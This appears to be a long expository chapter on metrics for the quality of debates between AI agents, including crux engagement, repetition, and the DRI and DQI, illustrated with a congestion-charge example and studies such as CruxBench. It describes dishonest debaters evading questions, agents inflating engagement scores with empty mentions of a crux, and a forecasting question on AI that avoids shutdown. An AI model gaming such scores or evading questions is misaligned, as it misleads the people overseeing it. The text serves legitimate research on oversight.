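| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them; 1: disparages them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker offers no compromise; 1: offers one that belongs in another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

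Two of the index's designers tested it on a February 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. They found 56 speeches with a demand and agreed on 461 of 504 coding judgments (91.5%). A third of these judgments were easy, because no speaker complained of an interruption, every speech mentioned the interests of some group, and nobody offered a compromise. Agreement on the remaining judgments was 87.2%. It was lowest for the level of justification, at 73.2%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Coders who had not designed the index might agree less often.

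Steenbergen and colleagues then added up the codes for justification, the common good and respect for groups, which tended to rise and fall together. This gave each speech a score from 0 to 6, with an average of 3.98. Respect for others' demands tended to be lower when the other scores were higher, although only nine speeches had all the codes needed for this comparison.

It is hard to say whether 3.98 is good because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, research on deliberation has no threshold for high or low quality. They use a case of best practice as a benchmark instead. An ideal debate would be a less useful benchmark, since Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) report that studies in fields such as social psychology find that deliberation rarely comes close to the ideal.

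In the congestion-charge debate, A's proposal of a moderate charge with a review would receive the top code for constructive politics, because it is a compromise on the question under debate. It would receive 0 for respect for counterarguments, because A ignores B's point about the early shift. C's question about whether the new buses would run before the charge begins would probably receive no code because it contains no demand, even though it does more than A's proposal to address B's objection.

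B's sentence about the cleaner raises a different problem, because a coder who treats it as an illustration would give it only 1 for justification. It could score 2 if everyone in the debate clearly understood the implied argument. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, the political theorist Iris Marion Young made a similar objection to deliberative theory in general, which she thought favoured a style of argument suited to well-educated, well-off men and marginalised the personal stories that disadvantaged people often tell. The DQI partly compensates for this, because B's concern for a low-paid worker would count as an appeal to the common good.

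Language models can usually produce complete justifications and polite acknowledgements in any quantity, so a high DQI score may be weak evidence that they dealt with an objection. In the Commons debate, a minister responded to a concern about pensions by saying it was an important issue that was being discussed with actuaries as part of a review. The coders gave her the top code for respect for counterarguments, and an agent could write a similar reply in every turn.

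### The Deliberative Reason Index

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) criticise the DQI for scoring mostly individual qualities and adding them up. They propose the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how the views of a whole group fit together. The idea is that how much people agree about the considerations behind a decision should match how much they agree about the options.

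Each participant completes a survey in private before and after the deliberation. It usually contains 20 to 40 statements about the issue, which the participant arranges from "most agree" to "most disagree", and a short list of policy options to rank. For every pair of participants $i$ and $j$, researchers compute the correlation $c_{ij}$ between their ratings of the statements and the correlation $p_{ij}$ between their rankings of the options. They then plot the pair as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the diagonal line where the two correlations are equal:

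$$d_{ij} = \frac{|c_{ij} - p_{ij}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A person's score combines the distances for every pair that includes that person, and the group's score combines its members' scores. Smaller distances give a higher DRI. Most groups score between 0 and 1, and a random pattern of answers scores about 0.

Suppose A and B had completed such a survey. Before the debate, their ratings of the considerations correlate at −0.4 and their rankings of the options at −0.6, so the distance is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. They mostly disagree about both, but to a similar degree, so they are consistent. After A proposes the compromise, they rank the options identically, and $p_{ij}$ rises to 1. If their views on the considerations have not changed, the distance grows to 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The pair would then be less consistent than before they agreed, and a consensus score would not show this.

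One of the study's cases was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The twelve jurors considered statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas" and ranked five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. The group's DRI, calculated across all 66 pairs of jurors, rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting score to misleading claims from both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who agreed about many of the considerations.

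The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. In the statistical model, taking part in deliberation raised it by 0.113, and activities at the start that built trust and shared norms added about 0.076 for each step on a five-level scale. In a study in Uppsala, two groups that deliberated improved substantially, while a control group that only completed the surveys did not. However, all the forums took place in Western countries, and only 387 of the 722 participants provided the survey data. If the more engaged participants were more likely to complete both surveys, the results would overstate the benefit.

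Conformity is the most important rival explanation. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it should usually lower the DRI, because people would change their preferences without changing their views on the considerations. They accept that the DRI would rise if people conformed on both, but note that participants answered in private, where conformity brought no social reward, and that pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent.

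These replies are weaker for language models. An agent that answers a survey with the transcript in its prompt may adjust all its answers to match the joint position, even though no other agent will see them. Agents that run on the same model may also connect considerations to policies in the same way, which could give them a high DRI before they debate. The DRI also does not use the transcript, so it cannot identify the turn where the reasoning went wrong. Niemeyer and colleagues describe it as an outcome measure, although it needs no answer key.

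### Agreement about the disagreement

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) expect good deliberation to produce both the consistency that the DRI measures and meta-consensus, which is agreement on what the disagreement is about. Meta-consensus can grow while people's positions stay as far apart as before.

Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish three forms of meta-consensus. In normative meta-consensus, people accept one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. A could acknowledge that hardship for early-shift workers matters and still put faster travel first. In epistemic meta-consensus, people find one another's disputed beliefs credible. B might doubt that the city will spend the revenue on buses but accept that a reasonable person could expect it to. Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are acceptable or on how the choice between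 them is structured.

Researchers can sometimes use people's rankings to test for the last form. If everyone agrees that the choice is about the level of the charge, their rankings should be single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite level and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Suppose B prefers no charge, but would take a high charge that pays for early buses over a low or moderate one that doesn't. B's ranking has two peaks because B cares about the buses as well as the level. A's compromise would then set a middle level of charge without addressing the main disagreement.

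A dialogue about HIV policy in Colorado is a harder case. Its 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. An activist wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the fundamentalists saw it as entirely a moral one. Neither side persuaded the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. Each side then accepted some measures it still found objectionable, such as moral education in schools or sexually explicit material aimed at gay men.

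A consensus score based on the participants' moral positions would not have shown this progress. Similarly, A and B could finish their debate at +2 and −2 but agree that the decision depends on whether early buses start before the charge. The city council would then know what to find out or change. But meta-consensus is not always desirable. Dryzek and Niemeyer stress that it always excludes some views. A group could, for example, agree to treat the early shift as irrelevant. The content of a meta-consensus and the way the group reached it therefore still need scrutiny.

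### From human deliberation to four measures

Pitre and colleagues apply ideas from this literature to debates between language models. They hold, among other standards, that agents should change their beliefs in response to others' arguments, that no agent should dominate, and that agreement should come from reasoned exchange rather than conformity. Crux engagement, repetition, claim retention and convergence trajectory each cover part of these older standards, but some assumptions that make sense for people do not hold for agents.

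The procedural view needs adjusting for AI debates, because the people with a claim to a fair hearing are the residents whose concerns the agents express and who would live with the decision. A, B and C will never pay the charge themselves, and B has no commute for the others to ignore. An AI debate can treat residents badly by leaving out or misrepresenting their reasons, even if every agent gets the same number of turns. It also cannot give residents the hearing they would get by speaking for themselves.

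Crux engagement is meant as a proxy for relevance. A crux is a consideration that would change at least one side's conclusion. Habermas's rules call for people to examine one another's claims critically, and Niemeyer and colleagues want a group to take all relevant considerations into account. A person who names a crux is usually reporting something about her own convictions, and others can hold her to it later. When an AI debater names one, the statement may not predict what the debater does. For example, B might write that an early bus would change its stance, then keep that stance when A promises the bus.

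A low repetition rate is meant to indicate progress, because participants who only restate their views give one another nothing new to respond to. But many debate systems run for a fixed number of rounds, so agents must write something in each one even when they have nothing to add. Repetition may then reflect the length of the debate more than the stubbornness of the agents. It may also be justified, as when an agent repeats a point that nobody has answered.

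Claim retention is meant as a proxy for whether a debate preserves reasons. The right to raise any point does little good if the point disappears before the group writes its conclusion. A human participant who loses an argument about early buses still has the concern and can take it to a journalist or a councillor. When an AI debate ends, the reader usually has only the text, and often only the joint position. If a reason is missing from what the reader sees, there may be no one else to raise it.

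The convergence trajectory is meant to represent warranted changes of mind, since on these views agreement is valuable only when reasons produce it. When a person changes stance, that is at least some evidence that their conviction has changed, and a private survey can help rule out social pressure. An agent's stance, however, may come from its instructions. Pitre and colleagues told their agents to remain faithful to an assigned persona while trying to reach a shared position, so an agent could follow the prompt either by holding firm or by giving way. When B moves from −1 to +1, a grader can't tell from the number alone whether B moved because of a persuasive reason, an instruction to cooperate, or a trained tendency to agree. The grader has to look in the transcript for an argument that answers B's objection.

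## Measuring whether a debate engages the crux of the disagreement

Crux engagement measures how much of a debate deals with the questions that could change a side's mind. To measure it, a grader first has to know which objections matter to each side. Suppose side B makes three claims against a congestion charge in round one. A complete answer to the claim about shops might leave B as opposed to the charge as before, while an early bus service might change B's mind.

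### What makes a question a crux

A crux is a sub-question to which the sides expect different answers, and whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion. In the congestion-charge debate, the best candidate is C's question in round two about whether the new buses would run before the charge begins. Suppose A expects the city to start the buses first, and would oppose the charge if it didn't. Suppose also that B expects the city to collect the money and delay the buses, but would support the charge if the buses came first. The question is then a crux for both agents.

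A topic can be important to a debate without being a crux. Suppose A proposes a congestion charge whose only purpose is to reduce peak traffic, and would drop the proposal if traffic stayed the same. If B also expects the charge to reduce traffic, their views on traffic can't explain why they disagree about the charge.

Debaters can clash on a point that isn't a crux. A and B could spend four rounds arguing about whether shops would lose customers under the charge, with evidence on both sides. If the answer wouldn't change either debater's position on the charge, the argument can't bring them closer to agreement.

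A strong argument is also easy to mistake for a crux. B's sentence about the cleaner is specific and hard to dismiss, but A can accept all of it, because the timetable shows that the outer districts have no early bus today. They disagree about whether those districts would have one by the time the cleaner has to pay.

### Double crux and recursion on one claim

The term comes from double crux, an exercise that Duncan Sabien described in 2017. It was part of the curriculum of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Two people who disagree about a conclusion look for another statement they disagree about, one that would change either person's mind about the conclusion if that person turned out to be wrong about the statement. They then investigate that statement together. The question about the buses is a double crux because a "no" would turn A against the charge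 and a "yes" would persuade B to support it.

Finding the crux depends on both people being honest about what would change their minds, but a debater who wants to win has a reason to hide it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when they had people debate tricky physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often escape a difficult question by ignoring it, pretending not to understand it or asking a new one. The debaters tended to repeat the most appealing part of their case, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

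In response, the researchers made the debaters *recurse* on one claim. Each debater supports an answer with several smaller claims and may object to the other's claims. The next round is only about one of those claims and the objection to it. This repeats up to a limit, and the judge decides who won the final round.

In one of the researchers' examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is only about whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and the one after that is about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater's total is too high because it counts 5 twice, once in the range up to 5 and again in the range from 5 to 10. To stop debaters from changing what they mean by "between", the researchers added a form of cross-examination in which a debater has to commit to one definition.

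Recursion makes it harder to evade a disputed claim, but that claim may not be a crux. A and B could spend the rest of the debate on the claim about shops even if their disagreement doesn't depend on it. In the primes example, the final round decides the whole debate because a wrong total must come from a wrong step. But A and B could each argue about the congestion charge without making a false claim, so the final round might not settle their debate. Before making them recurse, a designer would need some way to identify the cruxes.

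### The expected fall in disagreement

One test of a candidate crux is how much closer the two sides would be, on average, once they knew the answer to it. A and B first have to agree on what would count as success for the charge. Suppose they require that, after two years, peak traffic has fallen and early-shift workers still have an affordable way to get to work. A gives this a probability of 0.80 and B gives it 0.30. The candidate crux is whether early buses will run before the charge begins.

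| | A's probability of success | B's probability of success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| If the answer is no | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

These numbers also reveal how likely each agent thinks a "yes" is. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, its current probability is the average of its two later ones, weighted by the chance of each answer. For A, whose chance of a "yes" is $q_A$,

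$$0.80 = 0.85\,q_A + 0.45\,(1-q_A), \qquad q_A = \frac{0.80-0.45}{0.85-0.45} = 0.875$$

The same calculation for B gives $q_B = 0.10/0.45$, or about 0.222. A therefore expects the buses to come first and B does not. The grader has no reason to prefer either forecast, so the simplest choice is their average, $\bar{q}$, which is about 0.549. The expected gap after the answer is

$$0.549 \times 0.20 + 0.451 \times 0.25 \approx 0.22$$

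Learning the answer would thus reduce the gap from 0.50 to about 0.22, an expected fall of 0.28. In general, if $g$ is the current gap, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the gaps after a "yes" and a "no", the expected fall is

$$\Delta = g - \left[\bar{q}\,g_1 + (1-\bar{q})\,g_0\right]$$

Averaging the two forecasts makes little difference here, since the expected gap would be 0.21 with A's forecast alone and 0.24 with B's. The choice of forecast would matter more if a "yes" narrowed the gap and a "no" widened it.

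The test also shows why a crux has to be a question on which the sides expect different answers. If A and B gave "yes" the same probability, their expected difference after the answer would equal their current difference, so the expected gap could not be smaller than the current one. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that fuel will become more expensive, which would reduce traffic. If it does, A's probability of success rises to 0.90 and B's to 0.40. If it doesn't, they fall to 0.70 and 0.20. Either answer moves both agents by 0.10, but the gap stays at 0.50.

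The definition also requires that the answer change a conclusion, so a fall in the expected gap is not enough. If each agent supports the charge whenever it thinks the charge's probability of success is above 0.5, A would switch sides after a "no" and B after a "yes". A question that reduced the gap from 0.50 to 0.45 might pass the test without changing either agent's conclusion.

### Value of information

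The Forecasting Research Institute has applied similar measures to a real disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project with 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views as much as possible.

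The project used two measures. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person's belief would be expected to change on learning the answer to a question. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer would change people's beliefs relative to one another. A question is a *convergent crux* if two people expect to disagree less after learning the answer, and a *divergent crux* if they expect to disagree more. The expected fall in disagreement is a simple way to make the same comparison as VOD.

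The best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap for the median pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. The bus question removes more than half of the gap between A and B, so it is a clear example but an unusually powerful crux.

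Commonly discussed topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak cruxes. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about AI safety research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A question can therefore be very informative for one side but do little to bring the two sides closer to agreement.

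Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds, understandably, because people learn from those whose judgment they trust. But the answer contains no reason for or against either view. If B would support the congestion charge as soon as other critics did, the city would learn nothing about the charge from a debate over what those critics will do. A grader should therefore accept a crux only if it is about the policy.

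Researchers often calculate VOI as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. If $q$ is the probability that the crux resolves "yes", and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the beliefs after a "yes" and a "no", then

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

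| Question | Expected gap after the answer | VOI for A | VOI for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will early buses run before the charge begins? | 0.22 | 0.064 bits | 0.112 bits |
| Will fuel become more expensive? | 0.50 | 0.047 bits | 0.035 bits |

The price of fuel is informative for both agents but doesn't bring them closer to agreement, so a grader who ranked questions only by value of information (VOI) could mistake it for a crux. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) raises a related concern about confirmation bias, because many approaches to VOI favour making the most likely hypothesis more certain.

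### CruxBench

A debate system can engage cruxes only if its agents can find them. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Each model read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should resolve within a 30-day window. A separate model then determined whether and when the crux had resolved. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

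The market reveals only what happens after the answer that comes true, so nobody can calculate the VOI of a single crux from it. Dai and colleagues instead average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over all of a model's cruxes. For a belief that moves from $p$ to $p'$, this is

$$\text{KL} = p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the belief stays the same and grows as the belief moves. Its expected value over the possible answers equals VOI. For a single answer, it can be more useful than the change in entropy, as B's case shows. If the buses come first, B's probability of success rises from 0.30 to 0.65. B has changed its mind but is slightly less certain, because 0.65 is closer to 0.5 than 0.30 is. The entropy measure gives a loss of 0.05 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.38 bits.

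Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.016 bits. A crux that resolved at a random hour in the window would have scored 0.007, and one timed with hindsight to catch the largest price movement would have scored 0.129. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing, and the significance tests did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, when three other models learned how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had resolved, the average Brier score of their forecasts improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

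Small differences in wording had a large effect on the score. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market moved when the police made two arrests, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew about the arrests, and the stricter crux scored 0.002 bits. That low score reflects the timing of the news as well as how much the crux mattered.

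CruxBench measures how far a single shared belief moves, so it can't show whether a crux would bring two sides together. It also requires a question that resolves and a market where people bet on it. The method might be of some use to a city for forecasts about traffic or bus funding, but no market can settle how much hardship is acceptable for early-shift workers.

### Counting turns in the congestion-charge debate

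To measure crux engagement, a grader lists the cruxes, labels each turn according to whether it addresses one of them, and divides the number of such turns by the total. If $T$ is the set of turns and $K$ is the set of cruxes,

$$E = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}[\text{turn } t \text{ addresses a crux in } K]$$

A stricter version counts a turn only if it responds to the other side's reason for its position on the crux. Some researchers use "engagement" to mean how much agents change their stances. That is a separate measure, because an agent can change its stance without addressing a crux.

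The example leaves out round one, in which the agents set out their positions, so nine turns remain. The factual crux is whether early buses will run before the charge begins, and the value crux is how much hardship for early-shift workers is acceptable in return for faster travel.

| Rule | Turns that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the factual crux | A, B and C in round two | 3/9 = 0.33 |
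| Answers the other side's reason on the factual crux | B in round two | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Addresses the factual crux or the value crux | A, B and C in round two; A and C in round three | 5/9 = 0.56 |

In round two, A returns to the buses that the revenue could fund, and C asks when they would start. Both turns address the crux, but neither answers B's reason for doubting that early-shift workers would have a bus. B does answer A's reason. B accepts that buses would make the charge easier to defend, but points out that the early shift still has no way to get to work.

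The two extra turns under the broadest rule are more doubtful. In round three, A calls a moderate charge with a review "balanced", and C calls it fair. Both words imply a judgment about how much each party's interests should count, so a generous grader would include these turns. B only agrees that the proposal is reasonable, and the turns in round four repeat the joint position.

All three scores describe the same transcript, so a published score means little without the rule used to calculate it. Reporting the score for each round also helps. The factual-crux score falls from 3/3 in round two to 0/6 in the last two rounds, because the agents stopped discussing the buses as soon as A offered a compromise. The overall score of 0.33 does not show this drop.

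### Who names the crux

The easiest way to get a list of cruxes is to ask a model for one before the debate starts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether such a list matches the questions on which a model's reasoning actually divides. The study used forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The forecasting agent produced nine *rollouts*, or complete responses, for each game and about 30 for each event.

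Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They collected cruxes by asking a model to predict them in advance, by having a model extract them from a single rollout, and by having a model compare pairs of rollouts and list the factual questions on which the two took different sides. They then checked how well the first two lists matched the third, which drew on many rollouts.

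For example, the model predicted that the forecasts for the game between Iowa State and Kentucky would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One thing they actually disagreed about was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and grouped those with the same meaning into clusters. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists. A crux with no close match forms its own cluster, which can never be shared, so the overlap is hard to interpret on its own. They therefore calculated a permutation baseline by keeping the clusters fixed and randomly shuffling the cruxes' list labels. With 25 cruxes in each list, a cluster of two would contain one from each list about 51% of the time by chance.

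| Forecasts | List compared with the cruxes from many rollouts | Overlap | Permutation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball | from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus | predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus | from one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted and discovered cruxes overlapped much less than the shuffled lists used as a baseline, so the two sets cover systematically different things. This doesn't mean that random guesses would have predicted the cruxes better, because the shuffled lists were made of real cruxes from both sources. Differences in style explain some of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions about the basketball games, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell.

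Cruxes from a single rollout came closer to the baseline. This may be partly because the prompts for extracting cruxes from one rollout and from a pair were deliberately similar. Reber and colleagues note that they counted every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the missed ones would have changed a forecast. The models that made the predictions were small, and for the Metaculus events they saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The basketball result did go in the same direction for three other model families.

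The study compares repeated answers to forecasting questions rather than opposing agents in a policy debate, but it still gives good reason to distrust a list of cruxes that a model writes in advance. A debate that dealt well with what divided the agents could score poorly against such a list. A grader could instead compare A's and B's opening turns and list the questions on which they disagree.

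A list drawn only from the debate has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out anything the agents never mentioned. If B had said nothing about the early shift, the list might contain only traffic and shops, and the agents could score highly by discussing those two. People outside the debate can help fill such gaps. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled generalist forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views on AI risk. For the congestion charge, interviewees would include early-shift workers.

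However the list is made, a grader can test each candidate by rerunning the agents. The grader can try both answers on copies of a language model, whereas a prediction market shows what happens after only one. The grader would tell one copy of B that the early buses will run before the charge begins and another that they won't, then ask each for its probability of success. Repeating this with A would give the grader every number required for the expected-fall test.

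The rerun needs a control, because an agent may change its answer in response to almost anything in its prompt. The grader could run B again with an irrelevant fact, such as that the new buses will be green. If that changes B's answer as much as the news about the timetable does, B's reaction to the timetable is not evidence of a crux. The opposite problem arises if B is instructed to oppose the charge whatever happens, because B then has no cruxes for a debate to engage.

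### Does finding the crux improve a debate?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Disagreement Resolution, a debate format built around cruxes, and tests it on questions with known answers. The format draws on double crux and human mediation. Two models, called consultants, start with different answers. In each turn, a consultant reads the other's reasoning, lists the conflicts between them, decides who has the stronger argument on each, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then judges the result.

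The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
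| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. Part of this difference comes from debate's poor results, since judges were more accurate when they read two independent sets of arguments than when they read a debate. Disagreement Resolution improved on the independent arguments by only about five points. On average, it did slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant, although a judge would not usually know in advance which one that was.

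It is unclear whether cruxes caused the gain, because the two formats differ in at least two ways. Disagreement Resolution had consultants list their conflicts, and it also let them concede. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend their first answer to the end, even if they realized it was wrong. No condition let consultants change their answers without first listing their conflicts.

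The results suggest that much of the effect came from allowing the consultants to concede. Both pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on which consultant had conceded. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, going from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. A format that only asked each consultant to reconsider might have produced many of the same switches.

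However, the consultants did more than defer to the stronger model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a balanced sample in which each consultant was initially right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the two easier sets of questions, its accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 76.5%, compared with about 50% for always following the same consultant. On the hardest set, it ranged from 34.4% to 51.6%. The exchange therefore helped the consultants choose the right answer on the easier sets, but the benefit may have come from reading a competing argument.

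An experiment with four conditions could separate the explanations by varying whether consultants must name a crux and whether they may change their answers. Among consultants who may change their answers, naming a crux should add little if the freedom to concede explains the gain, but should still help if cruxes matter.

The prompt would also need to limit cruxes to points that could change a consultant's answer. Jiang and colleagues describe a crux as the source of the disagreement, but their prompt covers every concrete conflict, including differences in numbers and unstated assumptions. Many of these would be conflicts that could not change either consultant's answer. The experiment shows that a cooperative exchange can beat a rigid debate on questions with known answers, but it gives little direct support for using crux engagement as a score.

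### Value cruxes, joint cruxes and empty mentions

The expected-fall test assumes that someone will eventually learn the answer, but no event will settle how much hardship is acceptable, so there is no probability of a "yes" to estimate. A grader can instead vary how much weight an agent gives each consideration. Suppose A values faster travel at 10 points and counts the hardship as 6 points against the charge, which leaves 4 points in favour. If A gave the hardship twice the weight, the total would be 2 points against. A's conclusion depends on that weight, and if B weighs the hardship more heavily, the weight is a value crux.

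Leaving out value cruxes would make labelling easier but could miss most of the disagreement. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study of AI risk, the short-term questions explained little of the gap between the groups. Much of the gap seemed to come from broader differences in outlook, such as whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A debate confined to those short-term questions could get a perfect engagement score while addressing only a small part of the dispute.

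Including value cruxes makes the score easier to inflate. In the congestion-charge debate, two vague words, "balanced" and "fair", raised it from 0.33 to 0.56. To engage the value crux, A would have to give a reason for its weighting, such as why the time saved by thousands of bus passengers justifies charging workers who have no bus. Neither A nor C does this, so the strict score for the value crux is zero. Reporting separate scores for factual and value cruxes would show when a debate engages one kind but not the other.

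Cruxes may also depend on one another. Suppose B would accept the charge only if early buses ran first *and* low-paid drivers received a discount. If B thinks the discount is very unlikely, learning that the buses will run first barely changes its view, and learning about the discount has just as little effect if B doubts that the buses will run first. Testing one question at a time could therefore miss both cruxes. The grader would need to rerun B with both answers together, and each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations.

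The share of turns also doesn't measure how many cruxes the debate covers. Agents could spend every turn on bus timetables, never discuss the discount, and still score 1. A second figure, the share of cruxes on which at least one agent answered another's reason, would measure this. In the congestion-charge debate it is 1/2, because B answered A on the buses but no agent gave a reason on the value crux.

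Agents can raise the looser score just by mentioning a crux. If each agent had added "We recognise the need for early buses before the charge begins" to its turn in round four, the factual score would have doubled from 3/9 to 6/9 without anyone explaining how the city would provide the buses. A labeller can guard against this by quoting the reason under discussion and the sentence that answers it. Under this rule, the three additions would not count, and the strict score would stay at 1/9. An LLM judge could also do the labelling, though it might make mistakes.

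The strict rule has its own drawback. C's question about when the buses would start also gets no credit, because it doesn't respond to anyone's reason, even though it identifies the crux more precisely than any other turn in the debate.

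## Measuring repetition

Agents can discuss a crux in every turn without giving any new reasons. Suppose A and B spend four rounds on whether the early buses will run before the charge begins. In each round, A says that the city will keep its promise and B says that it won't. Their crux engagement would be perfect, but a reader would learn nothing after round one. Researchers measure repetition to detect debates like this.

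The repetition rate is the share of claim mentions that restate a claim already made in the debate. If a debate has $M$ mentions of $D$ distinct claims, every mention after a claim's first is a restatement, so

$$R = \frac{M-D}{M}$$

The difficulty is in counting $D$, because a grader has to decide when two sentences make the same claim.

### Three ways to recognise a repeated claim

The simplest method compares the wording of two sentences. The grader splits each sentence into pairs of neighbouring words, then divides the number of pairs they share by the number that appear in either. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) uses low word overlap between agents as a measure of argument diversity, and warns that higher diversity does not necessarily mean better performance.

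B could make the same point about the early shift in either of these sentences:

- "The outer districts have no bus early enough for the first shift."
- "People who live far from the centre cannot get to work by bus at dawn."

They have no word pair in common, so their overlap is 0 and the grader would count the second as a new claim.

Another method uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

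$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The embeddings of B's two sentences would normally be somewhat similar, since both sentences are about early journeys by bus, but the grader would still have to choose how much similarity counts as repetition.

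The third method is claim matching. An LLM judge extracts the claims from each turn and checks whether any of them restates an earlier claim. A good judge would identify B's second sentence as a paraphrase of the first.

Now consider two sentences that make opposite claims:

- "The new buses will run before the charge begins."
- "The new buses will not run before the charge begins."

They share seven of the ten word pairs that appear in either, so their overlap is 0.70.

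| Method | B's paraphrase | Opposite claims |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs | 0, a new claim | 0.70, probably a repetition |
| Embeddings | usually some similarity | usually very high similarity |
| LLM judge | should find the same claim | should find different claims |

Embeddings often rate opposite claims as similar, for much the same reason that word pairs do. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two added words that barely changed its meaning, and 0.98 to its negation.

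*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug had a similarity of 0.96 to a version changed to administer it. One check accepted every rewrite in the test, including all 56 that changed the meaning and all 15 that were faithful.

This happens because people can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but need many new words to paraphrase it. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full paraphrases shared about 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding setups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity score roughly 80 to 90% of the time. Embeddings therefore carry information about meaning, but differences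 in wording can hide it. The test was small, with ten pairs of texts for each combination of meaning and word overlap.

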